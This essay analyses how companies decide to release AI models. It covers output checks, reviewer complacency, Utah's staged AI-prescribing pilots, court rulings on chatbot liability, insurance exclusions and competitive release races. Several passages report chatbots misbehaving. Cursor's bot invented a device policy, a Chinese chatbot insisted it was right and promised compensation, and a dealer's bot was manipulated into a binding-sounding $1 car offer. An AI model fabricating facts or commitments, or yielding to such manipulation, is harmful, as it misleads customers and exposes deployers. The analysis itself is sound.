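Software can check an answer before the user sees it, by sampling the model again, comparing the text with its sources or looking for forbidden content. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, the two-answer safeguard removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers but also 7 of its right ones. Under the expected-cost rule, ignoring the cost of extra computation, the safeguard is worthwhile if 0.30 × L is greater than 0.07 × B, which means the loss from an error is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a correct answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost more right answers for each error it avoided, the threshold is about half. Most businesses would put the loss from an error higher than that.

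A stricter check can block too many correct answers. If Google had withheld every overview that Oumi's model marked as not fully supported, it would have lost more than half of its correct answers.

Checking a model's output against sources also misses errors in the sources themselves. The advice about glue would have passed because it matched the forum post. And a check built for ordinary users may not stop someone determined to get around it. Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription refills in Utah, had outside testers attack its system, and they found potential vulnerabilities. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state concluded that the safeguards still made harm to typical users much less likely.

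### Human review, and why it weakens

People can notice problems that nobody programmed a check for, but they tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers oversee an automatic engine monitor while doing other tasks in a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had no other tasks missed few failures in either case.

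Experienced reviewers catch more of a model's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Most of the suggestions were right. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

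These rates come from one task with planted errors, but they show how heavily the result of the worked example depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 46% of errors, the deployer gains five cents per answer instead of $1.15. If they catch 20%, review saves only what it costs, and the deployer still loses $0.60 per answer. A deployer can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in their work, as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto baggage scans.

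Stanford Law School's opinion piece *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* argues that as a chatbot earns trust, more people act on what it tells them, so a failure that nobody has tested for does more damage. Good performance therefore raises the loss from a failure (L), and the probability of failure (p) accounts for less of the risk.

### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah is testing a way to reduce review gradually. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first-time acne prescriptions. Patients fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their faces. The software scores the acne and chooses a treatment, or refers the patient to a doctor if its confidence is too low.

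The pilot first limits which medicines the system can prescribe. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it can choose from only eight, all applied to the skin. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot takes only adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that it excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, among others. These limits lower L before any doctor looks at a prescription.

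Review then loosens in stages:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| After the 500th | Review a sample |

Accounts of the last stage differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly samples, while HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

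Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two conditions besides patient numbers that the pilot must meet to move forward. The AI must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug.

The first condition is a reasonable filter, even with only 100 patients. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's own figure of more than 96% agreement with doctors. A system whose true agreement rate is 96% would reach 95 out of 100 about four times in five, while one at 90% would do so only about 6% of the time. But physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may agree with it too readily, as the radiologists did, which would inflate the score.

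Meeting the second condition may prove less than meeting the first, even though it sounds stricter. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have a reason for a hard stop and the AI catches all 10, it could still miss up to a quarter of such patients in the long run. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If those included many hard stops, they would be better evidence on this point than the first stage of the pilot.

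Reviewing a 10% sample in the last stage will miss most isolated errors, since each has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. Sampling is much better at finding repeated errors. If the AI makes the same mistake with 20 patients, there is about an 88% chance that a physician will see at least one of them. Because sampling may find a mistake late, it would be a poor safeguard for a drug that can do lasting harm in a week, though the delay is tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin.

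A staged rollout can also slow a pilot, as it did for Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the original plan, in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone. About three months after launch, a clinician still had to authorise every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

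Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. They continued the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before its own launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

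The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This brings the company's L closer to the patient's. The pilot is only two months old, so it is too early to know whether the stages work.

### Warnings to users

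A warning is easy to add, which may explain why it is often the first response to a failure. New York City added a disclaimer to its chatbot's website after reporters found that the chatbot gave wrong answers, and described the launch as a period of testing. Google puts "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI Overviews.

A notice under every answer doesn't show readers which answers to doubt. If 91% of answers are right, a reader who follows the warning must check about 11 on average to find one error, and most people probably won't. A warning only on doubtful answers would be more useful, but the deployer would need a reliable way to identify them.

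Apple tried clearer labels on its AI notification summaries and then went further. The feature condensed several iPhone notifications into one short summary. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts falsely said the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. Another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. The summaries appeared under the BBC's name, so the errors damaged its reputation even though it had not written them.

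Apple first promised an update to make clear which text came from AI. In mid-January 2025 it instead suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software and put the remaining summaries in italics. News summaries returned later that year with iOS 26, but users had to opt in, and Apple warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning. Making the summaries optional gives some control over this risk to readers, but not to the news organisations whose headlines Apple summarises.

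### Whether a release can be undone

Apple could switch the feature off because it controlled the software on its customers' phones. A company that hosts a model on its own servers has even more control. It can change the system prompt, add a filter, restrict the model's tools or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. A host can also withdraw a tool, as Meta did with its image tool, Muse Image, in July 2026 after a public backlash.

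Withdrawing a model quickly limits the number of errors that reach users. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and one in 10,000 is seriously wrong. If the company notices after four days and takes another day to withdraw the model, users receive about 500 seriously wrong answers, compared with 36,500 if it stays in use for a year.

A developer has less control over a model once it publishes the weights for download. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot delete people's existing copies or make them update. It also cannot see what those copies are doing, so it may learn of a fault late or never. Users can remove the system prompt and filters, or retrain the model to refuse less. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before a hosted launch of the same model.

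A compensating advantage of downloadable weights is that a business running its own copy can keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes, and can return to that version if a newer one disappoints. A business that rents a hosted model depends on the provider, which may change or retire the model on its own schedule. The provider can fix a fault overnight, but an overnight change can also introduce one.

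Deployers can reverse even a hosted deployment only if they still have an alternative to return to. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, which was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders within days. The association could shut the chatbot down, but that alone did not bring back the helpline staff. A rollback also does not undo the effects of advice that people have already followed or restore files that an agent has deleted.

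## What errors cost the companies responsible

A company that withdraws a model may still have to pay for errors the model has already made. This loss is L in the expected-cost rule, and most deployers can only guess its size. Developers and deployers face different parts of it. A customer who gets a false refund policy from an airline's chatbot will complain to the airline, and usually has no contract with the firm that trained the model. A developer is most exposed when it offers its own model to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Google does with AI Overviews. When the developer and deployer are separate companies, their contract determines which one ultimately bears the loss, and developers' standard terms commonly cap what they owe business customers.

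### When a company's chatbot misdescribes the company

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the reply, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

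Air Canada lost a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another.

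The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of C$670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made a C$20 slip in the airline's favour.)

The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about generative models than its fame suggests. The airline did not explain what kind of software its chatbot used, and it relied on contract terms without submitting them as evidence. A company that could show careful testing might have done better.

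Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave a more detailed judgment on 12 May 2026, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. Someone asked the chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website whether the clinic's managing directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, and in its next replies it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. The clinic said the chatbot drew only on the clinic's web pages and similar texts, none of which made such a claim.

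The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool under the clinic's control and cited as proof how easily the clinic had fixed it. After the first complaint, the clinic had switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The court also held the clinic responsible for the contractor that had set up the chatbot.

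It is harsh to judge a company by how easily it could fix an error, because it often learns which word to block only when somebody complains. The court answered that this question was obvious, since people considering a cosmetic procedure want to know how qualified the doctor is. That reasoning does not extend to errors nobody could expect, and the court left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question. The filter also has a drawback, since some of the clinic's other doctors did hold specialist titles and the chatbot can presumably no longer tell patients so.

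The clinic had to pay €260 for the warning letter and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. The court permitted an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), DLA Piper interprets the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

Neither decision turned a chatbot's promise into a contract. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* recounts how, in December 2023, a man tricked a Californian car dealer's chatbot into offering him a $70,000 Chevrolet for $1 and calling the offer legally binding. The dealership refused to honour the deal and took the chatbot down.

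### False statements about other people

Defamation is a larger concern for developers, because a general chatbot may write about anyone. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced a fictitious summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in the US state of Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the claim failed on meaning, fault and damages, any one of which would have been enough to defeat it.

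The court found that the text was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and did not believe the story. Walters also failed to show negligence. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's finding that Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. Nor did Walters show "actual malice", which American law requires when a public figure sues and which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. He also could not show any damages that he was entitled to recover.

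The warnings helped OpenAI on the question of meaning, but so did what Riehl already knew. The warnings would have counted for less if he had believed the accusation and printed it. Tedone also expects the court's assumption that users are sceptical to become harder to defend as people trust chatbots more. Proving fault may remain difficult for longer, because the developer holds most of the records that would show how careful it was.

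In another American case, a court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google may still win the suit.

### Who is the author of a search summary?

When users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and of citing phone calls that had never taken place. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

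On 28 May 2026 Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an injunction to the publisher and a related company. Search engines in Germany normally have to act on other people's content only after they learn of an obvious violation. The court did not apply this protection to the overview. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because some of the claims in it appeared on none of the linked pages. The court reasoned that Google could compare a summary with its sources and that people could use the internet well without one.

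Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse it, and that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it. The court also found no hint in the overview that its content might be unreliable, whereas Riehl had seen repeated warnings.

The publishers had complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They then used its online form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court suggested that a duty to check might begin only with such a complaint, but Google had received one and still had not compared the overview with its sources. The overview had changed by the time of the ruling, but Google had not formally undertaken to avoid the claims, and nothing stopped its software from repeating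 them, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) notes.

A Berlin court took the opposite view of authorship four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), it dismissed an application from a perfume company that objected to AI answers mentioning its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court saw the answers as a new way of presenting search results and thought the operator had no decisive influence over their content.

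The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning. In Munich the software had invented a connection between companies, while in Berlin it seems to have summarised real web pages fairly accurately. The perfume company in the Berlin case also relied on trademark and competition law. But the Berlin court's point about influence is hard to accept, because the operator chooses the model, its instructions and the form of the answer. Summaries that go beyond their sources are also not rare. In Oumi's test, more than half of Gemini 3's correct answers were not fully supported by the pages cited.

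Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). The Decoder expects the company to cite the Berlin decision (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on liability and lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich, but does not mention the Berlin decision.

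### Do courts expect error-free output?

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai asks whether liability depends on eliminating hallucinations or on reasonably reducing the risk of them. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China gave the clearest answer in December 2025. A student had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When the student objected, the chatbot replied that it was right, offered 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The student sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan.

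CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the claim failed partly because the chatbot's offer of compensation did not bind the provider. A chatbot is neither a legal person nor the provider's agent, and the student could not reasonably rely on the offer. The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the student had to prove fault.

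Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The court read this as a duty to act carefully, not to guarantee the result. A provider must screen strictly for illegal content, warn users clearly about the system's limits and use industry-standard safeguards. This provider had met those duties, and checking every answer to every possible question was not technically feasible. The court would have expected more of a service for health care, counselling or emotional companionship. It also found that the student had suffered no actual harm, so the case gives little guidance on what a provider would owe after an injury.

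On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance making ordinary fault the general rule for liability for harm from AI, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what the company did to prevent harm and how well each party could foresee and control the risk. A provider may also be liable if it is properly notified that its output violates someone's personality rights, such as reputation, and does not act promptly.

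The German courts in Hamm and Munich seem stricter because they ordered companies to stop without requiring proof of fault, but such orders don't award damages. The Hamm court threatened fines only for repeat violations that are the company's fault, so a company that has taken every reasonable precaution may avoid them. The Munich court banned specific claims about specific companies, which Google can try to filter out.

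These courts appear to expect reasonable precautions, and more of them when a company's chatbot answers questions about the company itself. None required a model that never errs. A clinic can list what patients are likely to ask about its doctors and check the answers before launch, but OpenAI cannot do this for every person ChatGPT might mention. A deployer therefore has the heavier burden for errors about its own business, while a developer mainly has to warn users, apply normal safeguards and respond to complaints. This pattern comes from only a handful of rulings in different legal systems, and higher courts may overturn some of them.

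Strict product liability would be harder on developers, because a claimant must prove that a defect caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a customer misled about a refund policy or a publisher whose reputation was damaged. A US federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son.

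### Customers who leave and clients who want their money back

Most errors never reach a court, but they can still be expensive. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who kept getting logged out when switching computers. In April 2025 Cursor's support chatbot, "Sam", told the user that each subscription covered only one device, a policy that did not exist. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others said they were cancelling. A company representative corrected the error three hours later.

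Nobody outside Cursor knows how many customers left, and some who announced they were cancelling may not have done so. If 500 customers paying $20 a month had left for a year, the company would have lost $120,000 in revenue, about 200 times what Air Canada had to pay Moffatt.

The British parcel company DPD suffered embarrassment more than any measurable loss. In January 2024 its chatbot swore at a customer and, at his prompting, wrote a poem about how terrible the company was. DPD blamed an update and switched the chatbot off. PYMNTS reports that one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours.

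The consultancy Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the country's welfare system, the Associated Press reported. A researcher had found that the report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work, but the refund came from Deloitte, whose name was on the report, and not from OpenAI.

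*AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an overview by the law firm Foley & Lardner, points out that staff have to find and correct a model's errors, which takes some software developers longer than writing the code themselves. A company loses this time even when no customer sees a mistake.

### Regulators and insurers

A regulator can act for many consumers at once, including those whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible breaches of consumer protection law and has reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

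The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and could change how it designs its models. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had good reason to mention every risk, so this is a warning rather than a forecast. Still, a design change would affect every user, whereas the Munich injunction covers a few sentences about two publishers.

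Some insurers do not want to cover this risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general liability policy that normally covers defamation. A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In July 2026 *Claims Journal* reported on growing interest in such exclusions.

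Errors that occur together are a particular problem for insurers. An insurer can spread the cost of one clinic's mistake over many customers, but a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of them in the same week. Exclusions from coverage will probably hurt small deployers most, because a large developer can pay an occasional judgment from its own funds, while a clinic or a local newspaper may have only its insurance policy.

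### Whether the costs are large enough to change a launch

Ordinary awards are far too small to delay a large developer's launch. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). About 280,000 awards the size of Moffatt's would equal 1% of that.

Awards also understate the harm, because few people sue over a few hundred dollars. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 customers the same false refund policy and each loses C$650. If one in a hundred makes a successful claim, the company pays C$65,000. If a regulator or a class action recovers the money for everyone, the company pays C$6.5 million. The same error can be trivial or serious for a medium-sized deployer, depending on how easily its customers can act together.

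Rare disasters matter more to a launch decision. Suppose that further testing would reduce the probability of a disaster by q, that the disaster would cost the company S, and that waiting would cost it R in lost profit. On financial grounds alone, waiting is worthwhile when

q × S > R

If waiting costs $20 million and the disaster would cost $1 billion, testing has to reduce the probability of disaster by more than two percentage points to justify the delay. If the disaster would cost only $10 million, no test could justify it. Developers seldom know q or S, so careful and hasty companies can both find figures to support their choices.

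Investors can impose a larger loss than any court has so far. According to Foley & Lardner, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value in 2023 after its Bard chatbot made a false claim about a space telescope in a promotional video. Shareholders were also worried about competition from Microsoft, so the false claim was not the only cause.

The risk of errors has affected how companies use generative models as well as whether they launch them. In early 2025 PYMNTS found that many companies were using generative AI to look up information for their human agents instead of letting it answer customers. One of its sources, a linguist at the software company ABBYY, attributed the growing caution to concerns about reliability. DPD and the car dealership switched off their chatbots only after the failures had become public.

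The losses can be severe for a company with one product, such as Character.AI, which both developed and deployed its chatbots. Once valued at over $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation.

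The lawsuits may not have been the only cause. Google had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, and in late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats and probably lost users as a result. These causes are hard to separate because the restriction was partly a response to the lawsuits and the public concern around them. If the court approves the sale, the service will keep running, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the buyer.

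## How rivals' releases change the decision

A developer that holds back a model loses profit while it waits, and it loses more if customers can turn to a rival's comparable product. Once a rival has launched, a model that seemed too unreliable in December can seem good enough in March, even if it makes as many errors as before. Google's release of its chatbot Bard followed roughly that timetable.

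### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. But by late 2022 the public could try LaMDA only in a few structured demonstrations. When ChatGPT became a sensation, employees asked at a company meeting in December whether Google had missed its chance.

The executives answered that chatbots were not accurate enough. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, as saying that the technology "can make stuff up". His example was that an unsure model might name elephants as the animals that lay the largest eggs. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022), Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also cited "reputational risk". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's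 Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes a CNBC report that Google was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explains that if Google's chatbot spread falsehoods, people might also trust its search results less, whereas a start-up had little to lose.

That same month Google's leaders declared a "code red". Pichai moved teams from other projects to AI products, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Android Authority. Android Authority adds that a chatbot could hurt Google's advertising business, so Google may have had a commercial reason for its earlier caution as well as a worry about errors. By January it planned to unveil more than 20 products and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features within the year, according to a *New York Times* report quoted on Slashdot.

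Google's first public demonstration of Bard, in February 2023, contained the false claim about a space telescope that preceded the fall in Alphabet's shares. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, describes a staff meeting on 2 March where one employee asked why the first big use for a model that is bad at keeping to facts should be search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, replied that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like search. Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, observed that the executives seemed to be moving away from search without naming specific alternatives. The new description lowered what Google promised, but did not help users who still took Bard's answers as facts.

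The fullest account of Bard's launch is a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February, a message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it drew nearly 7,000 views.

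The report also says that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation in March. Members of her team had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. At a meeting in December, she had suggested that some products might launch with 80 or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%, though child safety would still need 100%. Google opened Bard to the public shortly after the March evaluation and called it an "experiment". Employees said leaders had decided that people might forgive the shortcomings of a product with that label.

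Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that work on it. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a "limited experimental launch with continuing pre-training, enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers".

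Both accounts are compatible with reviewers objecting and senior people launching anyway, but they differ on whether Gennai overruled the objection or sent it to those entitled to decide. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later reported a more serious allegation from an unnamed former employee, that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before sending them to senior people. One anonymous source is weak support for an allegation that conflicts with Gennai's own statement. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google's checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

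The rival's launch could have changed Google's decision in two ways. It increased the business Google could lose by waiting, and Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its phones. It also showed Google that millions of people were using a chatbot that made things up, so the reputational risk may have been smaller than the executives had feared in December. A company that follows a rival because it has learned this may be acting sensibly, but one that launches only because it fears losing customers is accepting a risk it still considers too high. The employees' accounts contain signs of both motives.

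### Why Galactica came down and ChatGPT stayed up

Meta's Galactica had a very different reception. Meta put a demonstration of the model online on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Galactica was trained on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts, and Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. Users soon showed it inventing papers, attributing some to real scientists, and writing a confident article about the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down within three days but left the model available to researchers.

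ChatGPT also fabricated facts, and by mid-December The Independent had reported that it often gave convincing answers that were wildly wrong. OpenAI kept it online, and according to one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January.

Part of the explanation may be what each company promised. An invented reference defeats the purpose of a scientific tool, but someone who wants a poem or a draft email may never see one. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a research preview and warned that it could write plausible but incorrect answers. Post-training had made ChatGPT more helpful and more likely to refuse some requests. Meta had little to gain from defending a free demonstration to angry scientists.

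With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most. The comparison does show that fabricated facts alone are not enough to make a company withdraw a model. It also shows why Google could not simply infer its own reputational risk from another company's launch. The reactions to Galactica and ChatGPT suggested that the public would punish a large company like Meta for a chatbot's fabrications but forgive a small one like OpenAI.

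### A game of early release

In a simple game with invented numbers, a rival's choice can matter more than the quality of the model. Two firms each have a model that is not quite ready, and each can release it now or wait. The market is worth 10, which the firms split equally if they make the same choice. If only one releases now, it gets all 10. Releasing now also reduces a firm's payoff by h, which covers refunds, lawsuits, lost trust and any other consequences of the model's failures.

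| The firm's choice | Its result if the rival waits | Its result if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Release, with h = 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Release, with h = 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Wait | 5 | 0 |

If h = 4, releasing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 6 rather than 5 if the rival waits and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases. Both firms therefore release and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If h = 6, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both firms wait and get 5 each.

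The release decision switches at h = 5. At h = 4, a firm gains exactly 1 by releasing, whatever its rival does, so any extra cost above 1 would reverse both firms' decisions. Liability for errors could add that cost, and each firm would then be better off because the law had made early release more expensive for both.

The values differ for an established company. Suppose h = 7, because a bad chatbot would damage the company's other products. Suppose also that the company loses 4 if it waits while a rival releases, because some of its customers leave.

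| The incumbent's choice | Its result if the rival waits | Its result if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | −2 |
| Wait | 5 | −4 |

The incumbent waits as long as its rival does, because 5 is better than 3. Once the rival releases, the incumbent follows, because losing 2 is better than losing 4. It does so even though its model has not improved and it expects to lose money on the launch. The incumbent would do the same for any h between 5 and 9. This resembles what Google did, but the numbers were invented to produce that resemblance, so it is not evidence for the game.

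The game also leaves unclear why any firm would move first. A rival with h = 4 that expects the incumbent to follow would get only 1 by releasing, against 5 if both waited, so it should wait. But the 5 assumes that the rival would have half the market without launching anything, and OpenAI had hardly any consumer business in November 2022. If waiting would have left it with nothing, it was better off releasing even if the incumbent followed.

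The game leaves out several factors that would make waiting more attractive. For example, a late entrant rarely loses the whole market. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that, three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini was catching up. Google's months of caution had not ruined the company, and OpenAI's position was not secure even though it had released first.

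Other omitted factors favour release. Real firms can launch to a few users, learn from the failures and repair the model, so h may shrink after launch. A firm that waits gives up those lessons. The most important omission is harm to other people. The firms compare only their own gains and losses, so even if both release and earn 1, the outcome may be bad for the public, which has to live with the errors of two unready models.

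### Racing models and the conditions for cooperation

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more dangerous version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then has a 1 − s chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

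A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e is the enmity between them. Suppose that two teams both know the leader is ahead in capability by an amount d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, and it then wins without disaster with a probability of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore stays back only if

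s ≤ d/e

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the teams care only about winning (e = 1), it chooses the most safety it can, s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e = 0.5, it can choose s = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader chooses less safety when its lead is smaller, and two evenly matched teams take no precautions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. If so, public leaderboards, which already reward models for guessing, could also lead developers to cut testing by showing them how close their rivals are. But their model describes an ordinary chatbot launch poorly, because it assumes that only one team can win and that no team can do better in a later release.

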